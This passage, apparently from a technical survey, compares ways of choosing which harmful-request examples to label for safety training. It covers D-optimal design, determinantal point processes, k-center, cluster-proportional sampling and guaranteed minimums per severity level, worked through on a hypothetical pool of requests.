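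Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that D-optimal design optimizes the wrong quantity, because it reduces uncertainty about θ as a whole, while a reward model mainly has to order each pair correctly. An estimated reward difference of 5 ± 2 already makes the order clear, while 0.1 ± 0.5 does not, even though its uncertainty is smaller. Their greedy rule subtracts the size of the estimated difference from the uncertainty and selects the pair with the largest result for labeling.

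They tested it on Anthropic's data with the original human labels, in batches of 50 and averaged over 50 runs. D-optimal design started well but then improved little, while their rule stayed ahead of all the methods they compared. When the trained reward models had to pick the best of eight responses, the advantage over D-optimal design was smaller, and some of the confidence intervals included zero. Diversity still mattered. On artificial data, a method that selected only near-ties concentrated on pairs that all pointed in one direction and left the other directions uncertain. Combining the two signals looks better supported than using either alone, at least for average accuracy.

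Other work extends the idea to different kinds of feedback. *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (2024) applies D-optimal design when people rank several responses at once. *Fully sequential Gaussian process regression for preference learning* (2026) chooses each new comparison to maximize the expected increase in the log-determinant. This method isn't D-optimal in the classical sense because the information depends on the answers people give.

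### Computing cost

An exact k-DPP draw is practical for the running pool. The standard algorithm takes on the order of n³ steps, so 10,000 items require about a trillion, which takes minutes on a current computer. A million items would require a million times as many steps, and the similarity table alone would take up terabytes.

Several approximations and shortcuts reduce this, and some of them are risky for rare harms:

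- **A smaller matrix.** If similarities are plain products of embeddings with d dimensions, *Optimized Algorithms to Sample Determinantal Point Processes* (2018) shows how to work with a d × d matrix, and the draw remains exact. The limit of d chosen items still applies.
- **Random swaps.** A Markov chain method starts with any set and repeatedly exchanges items at random. The result only approaches the right distribution, and it is hard to check when it has come close enough.
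- **A random subset first.** A developer can draw 1,000 items uniformly and run the k-DPP on those. In the running pool, this removes about 12 of the 20 severe subtypes before the k-DPP starts.
- **A low-rank table.** The Nyström method estimates all similarities from those to a few landmark items. Réda, Rigaux and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Quality-Diversity Trade-offs for Large-Scale Batch Recommendation*, use it to make the cost grow only in proportion to the pool, for collections of up to millions of items.

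The low-rank table can prevent an isolated item from being selected. Suppose the landmarks are 10 random items from the hundred-item example. There is a 90% chance that C is not among them, in which case its similarity to every landmark is zero. The approximation then gives C a vector of length zero, so any set that includes C has zero volume and C can never get a label.

*Sampling from a k-DPP without looking at all items* (Calandriello, Dereziński and Valko, 2020) avoids this with a method that starts from a random part of the pool but still draws from the exact distribution. The share of the pool it must examine is about k² divided by the number of effectively distinct items. For 10 labels from a large, varied pool, that share is small. For 500 labels from the running pool, k² is 250,000, far more than the pool's 10,000 items, so the method may have to examine all of them.

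### When severe items resemble moderate ones

This view has a harder time with a severe item that is nearly a copy of common ones. Kathuria and Deshpande describe a similar case in image search. Results for "jaguar" include the animal, the cars and the car company's logo, but the logo is under-represented. They think a k-DPP would probably not correct this, because the logo resembles the animal in style.

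In version two of the hundred-item example, if the 90 login requests count as exact copies, a k-DPP with two or three labels picks the severe one, about the power grid, about 1.1% of the time. This is no better than k-center and worse than a random sample. Even if the severe request gets a label, a classifier may also need a labeled ordinary login request to learn how they differ. Otherwise it could treat every request about a forgotten password as severe. With three labels and a similarity of 0.99 within clusters, a k-DPP labels the severe request together with another login request about 1.1% of the time, compared with 3.0% for a random sample.

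Kulesza and Taskar note that a DPP can only represent negative correlations, so adjusting the similarities can never make two items more likely to appear together than if they were selected independently. A developer who wants contrasting pairs has to add them by some other rule.

The same difficulty arises in reward modeling within a single comparison. Suppose one answer contains a working recipe for a poison and the other contains the same recipe with a crucial step wrong. If their embeddings have a similarity of 0.99, the squared length of z is 0.02, compared with 2 for unrelated answers. At the same p, the pair contributes a hundredth as much to the information matrix as an unrelated pair would. Zhao and Jun's rule doesn't solve this, because both the uncertainty and the estimated difference in their score shrink with the length of z.

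Some of these comparisons may not be worth paying for anyway. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns that labels can become noisy and expensive when the two responses are too similar. This probably applies to the recipes, since telling them apart may take a chemist. It hardly applies to the power grid example, where a single phrase determines the label and any careful annotator can see it. The embedding distance is small in both cases, so a developer can't use it to decide which near-copies are worth paying to label.

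One possible remedy is to draw separately from each severity level, as with the fourth view's floors. In *On the Complexity of Constrained Determinantal Point Processes*, Celis, Deshpande and colleagues (2017) criticize separate draws because they can select two very similar items from different groups. In safety data, however, a severe request and its moderate near-copy could be the very pair needed for training.

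Another option is to change the embedding. Shen and colleagues measured differences in the last layer of the reward model, which they retrained after every round. Once a model has learned that the target of a break-in matters, requests about a power grid and about a forgotten password should lie farther apart, and the repulsion between them should weaken. But the model first needs some labelled examples of that difference, which a k-DPP on the original embedding is unlikely to select.

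## Third view: follow the data's own frequencies and label mostly common harms

Unlike k-center selection and DPPs, cluster-proportional selection gives full weight to every copy of a common request. The reasoning is that a bad answer to a common request harms more people, so a model should learn to handle common requests first.

### Total harm and the cost of labels

In the running pool, moderate items account for 63% of the weighted harm. Training that halved moderate harm would remove 14,500 units, while preventing every severe harm would remove only 10,000.

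This favours moderate harms but not a proportional sample, which uses 350 of its 500 labels on minor items that account for 15% of the harm. A developer who divided the labels in proportion to total harm would give 76 to the minor level, 315 to the moderate level and 109 to the severe level, which is nine more than there are severe items. So on these weights, the argument from total harm justifies labelling every severe item the developer can find.

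The argument also holds only if the pool's frequencies match real use. They don't if models wrote the prompts, as in PKU-SafeRLHF, or if the developer has already removed near-copies. Even in real traffic, proportional selection can use many labels on variants of one attacker's request.

Common harms may be cheaper to label. Hakimi and colleagues could use crowd workers to check comments for hostility, whereas OpenAI needed clinicians for conversations about suicide, and even the clinicians often disagreed. But the two tasks differ in many ways, so the contrast is weak evidence that severity itself makes labels expensive or unreliable. Mild material can be harder to judge than severe material. *STAR-1* (2025), a set of about 1,000 examples for making reasoning models safer, leaves out instructions that fit none of its eight harm categories. Some of these are borderline, such as politically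 controversial requests, and even people may struggle to decide whether they are harmful.

There is some direct evidence that neglecting ordinary requests makes a model handle them less safely. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) selects prompts that together activate as many safety-related features inside a language model as possible. Long prompts activate more features, so a simple greedy version tends to pick long jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. A model trained on those picks did better against jailbreaks but worse on simple harmful questions than one trained on prompts selected for how many new features they activated per word. If most harmful requests are short and direct, the greedy version did worse on the more common kind.

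### Estimating how often each harm occurs

A random sample also shows how common each harm is. If a level makes up a share p of the pool, the estimate from n random labels has a standard error of about

√(p(1 − p) / n).

With 500 labels from the running pool, the estimate for the moderate level is 29%, give or take 2 percentage points. For the severe level it is 1%, give or take 0.4 points, so it can reveal only a large change.

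Sampling each cluster in proportion to its size can reduce the error. The variance becomes the size-weighted average of p(1 − p) within the clusters, divided by n. This is zero if every cluster contains only one severity level, but the same as for random sampling if every cluster has the same mix. *LLM-Driven Online Aggregation for Unstructured Text Analytics* (2026) reports that sampling a dataset about films by fixed clusters did about as well as random sampling, apparently because the clusters didn't match the labels.

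A sample can overrepresent severe items and still give unbiased estimates. For example, a developer who labels all 100 severe items and a random 400 of the other 9,900 can count each of the 400 as 24.75 items. This works whenever every item has a known chance of selection above zero. Greedy k-center doesn't meet that condition in practice, because many items have almost no chance of selection unless they are the random starting point.

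### How rounding removes small clusters

Cluster-proportional selection takes four steps:

1. Compute an embedding for every item.
2. Group the items into K clusters, usually with k-means, which places K centres so that the sum of squared distances from each item to its nearest centre is as small as possible.
3. Give each cluster a quota equal to the labelling budget times the cluster's share of the pool, rounded to a whole number.
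4. Pick that many items from each cluster, either at random, nearest the centre or by some score.

*Diversify and Conquer* (2024) uses this method to choose instruction data and favours items with high quality scores in step 4. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) selects examples of Verilog, a chip design language. It rounds each quota to the nearest whole number and takes the items with the highest difficulty scores.

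With ten labels, the quotas in the hundred-item example are 9 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.1 for C. These round to 9, 1 and 0, so C never gets a label. In version one, where C is the severe item, this is worse than a random sample of ten, which includes C 10% of the time. *OnceSelect* (Dong, Pu and colleagues, 2026), a method for choosing image-and-text instruction data, rounds all quotas down and then gives the leftover labels to the clusters with the largest remainders. Here the one leftover label goes to B, and C still gets none.

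The pool in the running example has 20 items per label, so ordinary rounding gives no labels to clusters with fewer than ten items. Each severe subtype has five items and therefore a quota of 0.25 labels. Suppose, as in the DPP example, that each subtype forms its own cluster and the other 9,900 items form 990 clusters of ten. The largest-remainder rule then gives one label each to 500 of the clusters of ten and none to any severe subtype. A random sample of the same size would reach four or five of the 20 severe subtypes.

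Random rounding fixes this by treating the fractional part of each quota as the probability of one extra label, so C gets a label 10% of the time and each severe subtype 25% of the time. If the developer also picks items at random within each cluster, every item again has the same chance of selection. However, rare harms still get only about as many labels as they would in a random sample.

Proportional selection does better in version two, where the severe request about the power grid is one of the 90 login requests in A. With three labels, all three go to A, and the severe request has a 3.3% chance of getting one, compared with 1.1% for k-center. With ten labels the chance is 10%, and if the severe request is labeled, eight ordinary login requests are too, so a classifier can learn what sets it apart. These figures assume random picks. Picking items near the centre would probably miss the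 severe request, because the words about the power grid move it away from the others.

### Rules between proportional and equal

A developer can use proportional allocation, equal allocation or anything in between by making each quota proportional to the cluster size raised to a power a. Setting a = 1 gives proportional allocation, a = 0 gives equal allocation and a = ½ gives square-root allocation. The table shows the results for ten labels in the hundred-item example, with random picks within clusters. Under equal allocation, C can use only one label, so A and B share the other nine.

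| Rule | Labels in A, B, C | Finds severe item, version one | Finds severe item, version two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 9, 1, 0 | 0% | 10% |
| Square root | 7, 2, 1 | 100% | 7.8% |
| Equal | 4.5, 4.5, 1 on average | 100% | 5% |
| Random sample | 9, 0.9, 0.1 on average | 10% | 10% |

Square-root allocation looks like a good compromise here, because it always finds C and loses little in version two. In the running pool, with random rounding, it reaches about seven of the 20 severe subtypes on average, about as many as a random k-DPP draw. Equal allocation reaches about ten, and proportional allocation five.

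These results assume that each rare harm has its own cluster, which depends on K. With K = 2, k-means must merge two of the three clusters in the hundred-item example. Merging groups of n and m near-copies adds 2nm/(n + m) to the sum of squared distances, which is 1.8 for B and C, 1.98 for A and C, and 16.4 for A and B. C therefore joins B, since that merge adds the least. Proportional allocation now gives the merged cluster one label, and a random pick selects C 10% of the time, whereas C got no label when it had its own cluster. Equal allocation gives the merged cluster five labels, which include C 50% of the time, down from 100%. A larger K helps rare harms only if the allocation rule gives small clusters at least one label.

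With too many clusters, k-means starts to split the large groups, and equal allocation then gives several quotas to the same common request. With one cluster per item, equal allocation is the same as random sampling.

Dong and colleagues tried 32, 64, 128 and 256 clusters when choosing 15% of 624,610 examples. The resulting models reached 98.2%, 97.3%, 99.2% and 97.2%, respectively, of the performance of a model trained on everything. These figures show no clear trend, and each seems to come from a single training run, so the best result may be partly luck. Even with 128 clusters, the average cluster had about 4,900 items, enough to hide many rare harms.

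Some clustering algorithms set the number of clusters automatically and leave unusual items unassigned as "noise". *PsychoSafe* (2026), which groups the names of risk categories from existing safety datasets, compared settings partly by how many names they left unassigned. A developer who clustered prompts this way would have to decide what to do with the noise, since items outside every cluster have no quota. A severe request unlike any other in the data could easily be among them.

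### Typical examples and the size of the budget

The case for common material is strongest when the budget is very small. Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, explain this with a model in which the data fall into a common region that is easy to learn and a rare region that is hard to learn. In their example, 80% of the data are common and the error after m labels is

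0.8·exp(−m₁) + 0.2·exp(−0.1·m₂),

where m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of labels in the common and the rare region. Starting from a proportional sample, moving a little of the budget to the common region lowers the error if exp(−0.78m) is greater than 0.025, that is, if m is below about 4.7. Above that, the rare region deserves extra labels.

The switch comes earlier if mistakes in the rare region are worse. If each of those mistakes is ten times as bad, the threshold falls to about 1.8 labels, and at 40 times it falls to zero. The result of Hacohen and colleagues therefore supports labeling mostly common harms only when errors are similarly serious.

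TypiClust, the selection method from Hacohen and colleagues, makes as many clusters as there will be labelled items. From each of the largest clusters without a label, it takes the most typical item, the one with the smallest average distance to its 20 nearest neighbours. With ten labels on CIFAR-10, and a training method that also learned from the unlabelled images, it reached 93.2% accuracy, an improvement of 39.4% over random selection. Accuracy dropped when Hacohen and colleagues picked random or atypical items from each cluster, and also when they picked typical items without clustering. On a version of CIFAR-10 with unequal classes, TypiClust again won with few labels but lost with many.

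A rare harm can still get a label this way. With three labels in the hundred-item example, TypiClust makes three clusters and labels one item from each, including C. But in the running pool it would have only 500 clusters for 1,010 groups of near-copies. Merging small groups adds the least clustering error, so the severe subtypes would tend to be merged first.

Later work has blurred the contrast between small and large budgets. In *Uncertainty Herding*, Bae, Oliveira and Sutherland (2024) point out that the line between the two varies from problem to problem. They propose a single objective that shifts gradually from covering the data to labelling items the model is uncertain about, and report that it matches or beats the best existing methods in nearly all their tests. *Conformal Cross-Modal Active Learning* (2026) found that TypiClust worked well early but ran out of typical items after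 several rounds and stopped before using the whole budget. *Unsupervised Transfer Clustering for Mitigating Cold Start in Active Prompt Learning* (2026) starts with no labels on eight image datasets. Choosing the items that fit their clusters most confidently gave the best average accuracy, and choosing cluster centres also did well where the clusters were clearly separate.

The results for text are mixed. *Modeling Data Diversity for Joint Instance and Verbalizer Selection in Cold-Start Scenarios* (2025) compares methods on film reviews with 32, 64 and 128 labels. A method listed as TPC, Hacohen and colleagues' abbreviation for TypiClust, slightly beat random sampling in all three cases, but k-center beat both. On restaurant and business reviews rated from one to five stars, with 32 labels, TPC did best, followed by random sampling and then k-center.

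*Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) found a pattern in language models similar to the original result. Text to which the model already assigned high probability gave faster early gains, especially for small models, while low-probability text became more useful for larger models with enough training. *PPL-Factory* (2026) does nearly the opposite, selecting easy examples when it can keep much of the data and medium-difficulty examples when it can keep little. Both papers study reasoning and other general tasks, so they provide little guidance on how many labels a safety team needs before it should turn to unusual harms.

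### Adding the model's loss

Frequency also says nothing about what the model already handles well. The method of Axiotis and colleagues, called sensitivity sampling, takes this into account. An item e in a cluster with centre c has, at each draw, the probability

p(e) = [ℓ(c) + Λ·d(e, c)^z] / (the sum of the same expression over the whole pool).

Here ℓ(c) is the model's loss at the centre, d is the distance in the embedding and Λ limits how fast the loss can change within the cluster. Weighting each of the s drawn items by 1/(s·p(e)) makes the weighted total of their losses an unbiased estimate of the pool's total loss. The error is likely to be at most ε times the sum of the total loss and twice a clustering cost that grows with the spread of the clusters. For ε = 0.1, this takes 207 draws, whatever the size of the pool.

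Measuring a classifier's loss at a centre requires a label, so the centres use up part of the labelling budget. In their image experiments, Axiotis and colleagues used 20% of the budget on random items to train a first model, 20% on centres and 60% on weighted draws. For the running pool, this would mean 100, 100 and 300 labels. Labelling the centres amounts to equal allocation with one label per cluster, so in version one, with three clusters, C gets a label before any sampling starts.

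If the model's loss is ten times as high at B as at A and C, about half of the draws go to the nine items in B, compared with 9% in a random sample. The weights cancel this emphasis because each item from B counts a tenth as much as one from A. A developer who wants the model to learn more from a neglected harm would therefore have to drop or change these weights.

The formula in version two includes the loss on the severe request only if that request is the centre. The centre of A is most likely an ordinary login request that the model handles well, and the short distance to the severe request adds little, so the severe request has almost the same chance of being selected as its neighbours.

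The measured gains are small. With 2,000 labels, the loss-based version reached an accuracy of 92.0% on MNIST, 81.4% on a similar set of clothing images and 45.9% on CIFAR-10. Random sampling reached 91.3%, 80.9% and 45.9%, and k-center 91.3%, 76.9% and 44.9%. When Axiotis and colleagues fine-tuned a translation model on about 1% of the data, accuracy was 0.59 with random sampling and 0.60 with their method. Training on all the data gave 0.70. *Fault Tolerant Coresets* (2026) compares sampling rules for summarising data with k-means. In one test, exact sensitivity scores gave a distortion of 1.080 and the usual approximation gave 1.115. A simpler sampling rule did as well as the exact scores.

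### What recent methods do with small clusters

Several recent methods don't tie quotas to cluster size. *CLIVO* (2026) learns how much to take from each cluster of image-and-text data by checking which mixture helps on the target tasks. With 100,000 examples it scored 69.20 on average, compared with 66.99 for a random sample and 71.23 for all eight million examples. Using a more elaborate method instead of random picks within clusters added only 0.39 points, so the quotas seem to matter more than the choice of items. *ClusterUCB* (2025) shifts its budget towards clusters whose sampled items most influence a target task. With either method, a small cluster of severe requests could get many labels, but only if the target tasks include severe harms.

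Other methods give clusters more equal weight. *Clustering-Based Balanced Sampling and Allocation with Data Parallelism for High-Performance Fine-Tuning* (2026) evens out the clusters before sampling. On programming data, its advantage over random sampling grew as the budget shrank, and the number of clusters made little difference. *FairJudge* (2026), which selects data to train a model that compares answers, balances its sample across combinations of topic cluster, difficulty and winning answer. A safety team could replace difficulty with severity, but it would need a severity estimate for every item.

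Methods that assign one label to a whole cluster are the most likely to miss rare harms. *TBDFiltering* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, 2026) filters web text by having a language model score up to 100 documents per cluster. It keeps the whole cluster if the average score is clearly high, discards it if the average is clearly low, and otherwise splits it and repeats the process. *Fast LLM-Based Semantic Filtering* (2026) gives every document in a cluster the sample's majority label if enough of the sampled documents share it.

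This saves many labels when an occasional mistake does little damage. In Busa-Fekete and colleagues' tests, models trained on the filtered text did 1% to 5% better than those trained on unfiltered text. But in a large cluster where 1% of the items are severe, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them. In version two, even reading all 90 login requests wouldn't help, because ordinary requests make up 98.9% of the cluster, enough to pass a 95% agreement threshold.

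## Fourth view: guarantee each severity level a minimum

With three labels, each of the first three views selects the severe request in version two of the hundred-item example at most about 3% of the time, because it sits among 89 ordinary login requests that look almost the same. The developer can ensure it is labelled every time by putting severe items in their own stratum and guaranteeing that stratum one label. This floor works wherever the item sits in the embedding, so it also covers the severe item in version one. However, it protects only items placed in the right stratum, so something has to recognise them as severe before people label them.

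Floors are also easy to audit. Anyone can count how many labels went to the severe level and how many of those items people judged to be severe. Checking a covering radius or a volume requires the embedding and software the developer used.

A floor doesn't require a numerical weight for each harm either. A developer who guarantees 20 labels to severe items doesn't have to decide whether one severe item counts as much as a hundred rude remarks or a thousand. The floor still involves a tradeoff, since the 20 labels have to come from other levels, but people can agree on it without agreeing on how much worse one harm is than another.

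### Setting floors and sharing out the rest

Suppose level i has n_i items and a floor of f_i, and the labelling budget is k. The developer chooses numbers of labels k_i such that

f_i ≤ k_i ≤ n_i for every level, and k₁ + k₂ + … + k_m = k,

where m is the number of levels. This is possible only if no floor exceeds the size of its level and the floors add up to no more than the budget. Once the developer has settled on exact numbers k_i, they are quotas.

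Guaranteeing a minimum for a rare level can take few labels from the other levels. In the running pool, a proportional sample of 500 has five severe labels. Raising that to a minimum of 20 takes about 11 labels from the minor level and 4 from the moderate level, if those two levels keep their proportions to each other.

Floors usually leave part of the budget over. One simple rule shares it out as follows:

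1. Give every level its floor.
2. Give the next label to whichever level has the fewest labels so far and still has unlabelled items.
3. Repeat step 2 until the budget runs out.

Suppose the floors in the running pool are 50 for minor, 250 for moderate and 20 for severe items. The remaining 180 labels go first to the severe level, then to the severe and minor levels in turn. The severe level runs out of items at 100, and the rest go to the minor level, giving 150 minor, 250 moderate and 100 severe labels. With no floors, the same rule gives 200, 200 and 100. The moderate floor is useful here because it moves 50 labels from minor to moderate items, and minor items would get only 76 labels in proportion to their total harm.

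*One Model to Critique Them All* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2025) used a similar rule, without explicit floors, to choose training data for ToolRM, a family of reward models that score how well a language model calls software tools. The researchers took tasks from seven public datasets and had five language models answer them. A program scored each answer from 0 to 1 by comparing its tool calls with the correct ones. Two answers to the same task formed a pair if their scores differed, and the size of the difference measured how strongly one answer was preferred over the other. Like severity, this difference is graded, and some levels can be much rarer than others.

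Their sampler, Balanced Multi-Dimensional Sampling, chose 30,000 pairs in four steps:

1. Group the pairs by source dataset and by score difference, in ten steps of 0.1. This makes up to 70 groups.
2. Rank the pairs within each group by complexity, which is the number of tool calls in the correct answer plus the number of their arguments.
3. Start with the smallest group. If it is no larger than an equal share of the remaining budget, take all of it and go on to the next smallest.
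4. When a group is larger than an equal share, split the remaining budget evenly among the groups that are left, and take the most complex pairs from each.

With 70 groups, the first equal share is 429 pairs, so any group with fewer pairs than that is included in full. This matters because the sources ranged from 1,724 to 59,960 conversation segments.

Li and colleagues tested the models on 2,983 pairs and counted an answer as correct only if the model preferred the better response in both orders. Their best model scored 71.9%, compared with 67.2% for the same model trained on 30,000 random pairs. Balance may not explain the difference, because random sampling also reduced average complexity from 5.83 to 4.43, which probably accounts for part of it. Accuracy peaked at 30,000 pairs and was lower at 40,000, when the sampler had to take simpler tasks. The setting was easier than safety labelling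 in one respect, because a program had computed every pair's score difference exactly before sampling.

### Why a floor needs diversity inside it

Taking the most complex pairs first doesn't prevent near-copies within a group. A safety team that filled its minimum for severe items with those of highest proxy severity could end up with 20 versions of the same attack.

Picking at random within the level is better, but it also selects some subtypes more than once. The table shows how many of the 20 severe subtypes in the running pool get at least one label. The last two rows assume that the embedding separates the subtypes completely.

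| Selection | Severe labels | Subtypes reached, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Random 500 from the whole pool | 5 on average | 4.5 |
| Floor of 20, random picks | 20 | 13.6 |
| Floor of 20, k-DPP, similarity of 0.99 within subtypes | 20 | 18.7 |
| Floor of 20, greedy k-center | 20 | 20 |

The 13.6 comes from the chance that random picks miss all five items of a subtype, which is

(80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.32.

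Random picks would need about 44 severe labels to reach 19 subtypes on average. The chance that 20 random picks reach all 20 subtypes is less than one in a million.

The advantage shrinks if the embedding separates the subtypes badly. Suppose the five texts in each of two subtypes look nothing alike, while the other 18 subtypes are still tight clusters. The severe level then has 28 groups that are equally far apart. If greedy k-center breaks ties at random, its 20 labels cover about 15 subtypes, only slightly more than random picks would. If the embedding contains no information about subtypes, diverse selection should do about as well as random selection.

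Floors also reduce the main weakness of k-center selection, its preference for outliers. Garbled text can use labels reserved for the severe level only if the proxy mistakes it for severe material, and even then it doesn't reduce the labels reserved for other levels.

### Separate runs or one rule for all levels

A developer can run a diversity rule separately within each severity level, or run one rule over the whole pool and require the result to meet the quotas. These can produce quite different sets, because separate runs ignore similarities between items at different levels.

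For DPPs, the joint version is the partition DPP, which Celis, Deshpande and colleagues (2016), in *How to be Fair and Diverse?*, proposed for choosing images that are varied and also balanced by gender. It gives a set S that meets the quotas the probability

P(S) = det(L_S) / (the sum of det(L_T) over all sets T that meet the quotas),

and every other set a probability of zero. In other words, it is a k-DPP conditional on the quotas. Celis, Keswani and colleagues (2018), in *Fair and Diverse DPP-based Data Summarization*, proved that no other distribution that respects the quotas is closer to the original k-DPP, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

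Drawing from a partition DPP is harder than drawing from a k-DPP. Repeating ordinary k-DPP draws until one meets the quotas can be impractical. In the running pool, where each subtype consists of exact copies, fewer than one draw in a billion would contain 20 severe items. Celis and colleagues found an exact method for constrained DPPs that uses polynomials. Multiplying the weight of every severe item by a variable z turns the sum of all the determinants into a polynomial in z. The coefficient of z²⁰ is the total weight of the sets with exactly 20 severe items. The algorithm can recover these coefficients by evaluating the polynomial at enough values of z, then use them to draw a set with the right probability.

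This takes polynomial time when the number of levels is fixed, but the bound on the running time depends on the product of the level sizes, which is about 2 billion in the example pool. With many levels the problem becomes #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a class of counting problems with no known fast algorithm.

For larger pools, Celis and colleagues proposed a faster approximate method in 2018, called Sample and Project:

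1. Choose any level that hasn't filled its quota.
2. Pick one of its items at random, with probability proportional to the squared length of its vector.
3. Subtract from every vector in the pool the part that points in the direction of the picked one.
4. Repeat until all the quotas are full.

After step 3, a near-copy of a picked item has almost no length left, so it is unlikely to be picked later. With 1,000-dimensional embeddings, choosing 500 of 10,000 items takes about 5 billion operations, which a computer can do in seconds.

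The method's guarantee is of little use for rare harms. It limits how far a set's probability can exceed the correct one, but only if every level varies in all the directions in which the pool varies. That condition fails in the running example, because the 100 severe items can span at most 100 dimensions and a plain-similarity k-DPP needs at least 500 to choose 500 items. Celis and colleagues give an example in which the method almost never produces a set with any volume, because picks from a large part use up all the directions available to a small one. Filling the small part's quota first would avoid the problem there, and starting with the severe level seems sensible in general.

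They tested the method on 5,000 records from a census income dataset, selecting 400 at a time. The table shows the average logarithm of the determinant, where a higher value means a more varied selection. The standard deviations are between 11 and 17.

| Quotas | k-DPP without quotas | Separate k-DPPs | Partition DPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half men, half women | 489 | 410 | 490 |
| Men and women in proportion | 489 | 409 | 482 |
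| Half Caucasian, half non-Caucasian | 487 | 366 | 476 |
| Caucasian and non-Caucasian in proportion | 487 | 426 | 488 |

A random sample without quotas scored −67. The quotas barely reduced the variety of the partition DPP's selection, even when non-Caucasian people went from 14% of the records to half of the selection. They reduced variety much more with separate runs.

But the smaller group still had about 700 records to choose from. The 2016 experiments tested a smaller group, using images of scientists and painters. Celis and colleagues reduced the male images to as little as 10% of the pool and still required half of the 40 selected images to show men. This time, an unconstrained k-DPP achieved significantly more variety than the partition DPP, which they attribute to the limited choice in the smaller group. In the 2018 repetition, the difference was in the same direction but not significant.

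A severe level could be much smaller still. If each severe subtype in the running pool consists of exact copies, any set with more than 20 severe items has zero volume. A partition DPP with a severe quota of 21 is then undefined unless the developer adds the identity matrix to the table, as in D-optimal design.

A 2016 result supports combining floors with a diversity rule. Celis and colleagues set quotas for gender alone, then measured balance across all four combinations of gender and profession. The partition DPP did better than random sampling, the unconstrained k-DPP and separate runs. In safety data, a diversity rule might similarly spread labels across topics when the floors concern only severity. But these experiments measured the variety and balance of the selected sets, and did not test how training on such a set affects a model.

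### Near-copies across levels

In version two, separate runs and the partition DPP give different results. Suppose the quotas are one severe item and two others, and the items within a cluster are exact copies. Both methods label the severe request, which is about the power grid. Separate runs then pick two varied items from the other 99, and these include an ordinary login request 99% of the time. The partition DPP never includes one, because it would add no volume to a set that already contains the severe request. If the similarity within clusters is 0.99 instead, separate runs include a login request 99% of the time and the partition DPP does so 66% of the time.

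Separate runs are better for training a severity classifier, which may need both requests for contrast. A joint rule makes better use of the budget when people write model responses for fine-tuning and the developer wants the same refusal to both requests, because the second label then adds little. A developer who needs only some contrasting pairs could use a joint rule for most of the budget and reserve a few labels for the moderate items nearest to the severe ones.

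Distance-based rules under quotas differ in how they treat such pairs. In *Diverse Data Selection under Fairness Constraints*, Moumoulidou, McGregor and Meliou (2020) study fair max-min selection, which meets the quotas while making the smallest distance between any two chosen items as large as possible. They show that an obvious greedy method can fail badly. The method repeatedly adds the request farthest from those already chosen until one level is full, then continues with the other level. Suppose three moderate requests lie on a line at positions 0, 6 and 10, a severe one lies at 0.1, and the quotas are two moderate and one severe. Whichever moderate request the method starts from, it selects the one at 0 and must then take the severe one, only 0.1 away. Choosing the requests at 0.1, 6 and 10 would have kept all of them at least 4 apart.

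For two groups, such as severe and non-severe items, their algorithm first runs farthest-first traversal on the whole pool, ignoring the groups. If the severe group is short of its quota, the algorithm adds the severe items farthest from those already chosen and drops the nearest non-severe item for each one added.

This guarantees that the smallest distance between chosen items is at least D/4, where D is the best possible smallest distance. The greedy steps keep items within each group at least D/2 apart, so only an added severe item and a non-severe one can be closer than D/2. By the triangle inequality, at most one chosen non-severe item can lie within D/4 of an added item, and the swap drops it. In version two, the dropped item would be the ordinary login request that the classifier needs for contrast.

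Moumoulidou and colleagues give an algorithm for m ≥ 3 groups that guarantees 1/(3m − 1) of the best possible smallest distance, or one eighth for three severity levels. It guesses the best distance γ and thins out each level until its items are at least 3γ/8 apart. It then links all items less than γ/8 apart and allows at most one label in each linked cluster. A network-flow calculation checks whether every level can still fill its quota, and a search over γ finds a good guess. They also describe a method that guarantees one fifth, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of labels, so it is practical for about 10 labels but not for 500. No fast algorithm can guarantee more than half unless P = NP.

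Fair k-center minimises the covering radius under the same quotas, so it guarantees that some items from each level are labelled, whereas the colourful version guarantees only that some are covered. Moumoulidou and colleagues recount that an early fast algorithm guaranteed a radius within 3·2^(m−1) − 1 times the optimum for m levels, or 11 times for three levels, and that later ones reduced this to 3 times for any number of levels. Greedy k-center without quotas achieves 2 times. Fair k-center doesn't require chosen items to be far apart, so its best solution may contain two near-copies from different levels.

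A more serious problem is that it can miss rare harms. The running pool, with the clusters described earlier, has 1,010 groups of near-copies. Because 500 labels leave at least 510 groups uncovered, the radius is 1.41 whichever items are chosen. All choices of 20 severe items therefore have the same score, including one that covers only four subtypes. Running k-center separately within the severe level covers all 20 subtypes. A joint partition DPP or fair max-min rule also avoids the problem if the items within each subtype are exact copies, because choosing two from the same subtype would reduce the DPP's volume or the max-min rule's smallest distance to zero.

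### Objections to floors

A minimum can have a stated reason, despite the objection that any particular number is arbitrary. In the running example's pool, 20 is the smallest number that can give every known severe subtype one label, and anyone who disagrees can challenge the list of subtypes. The mathematics doesn't make 20 the right number, and working out how much each further label would help takes information about the model. But severity weights are no less arbitrary, and their effects are harder to see.

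Level boundaries cause another problem. If 100 labels in the running pool go to severe items and 200 to moderate ones, every severe item gets a label, while a moderate item has a 7% chance under random selection. Two almost equally harmful requests on either side of the boundary therefore have very different chances of being labelled. People also disagree about where the boundary is. Yin and colleagues had six annotators grade 200 responses, with at least three grading each response. Agreement was 0.53 on a measure that treats all disagreements alike, and 0.67 on one that counts a one-level difference as less serious. (On both scales, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.) This suggests that many disagreements were between neighbouring levels.

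One remedy is to let the levels overlap, so that a borderline item counts as both moderate and severe. Moumoulidou and colleagues extended fair max-min selection to overlapping groups, and for three groups the guarantee remains one eighth. The developer would have to limit how many borderline items count towards the severe minimum, because otherwise they could fill it without any clearly severe items.

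The third difficulty is that the number of strata grows quickly. PKU-SafeRLHF has three severity levels and 19 topics, which form 55 combinations, excluding two with no cases. A budget of 500 gives each combination about nine labels. If the developer also wants ten languages, there are 550 strata, too many for each to get even one label. The algorithms' max-min guarantee also weakens, falling to 1/164 with 55 groups.

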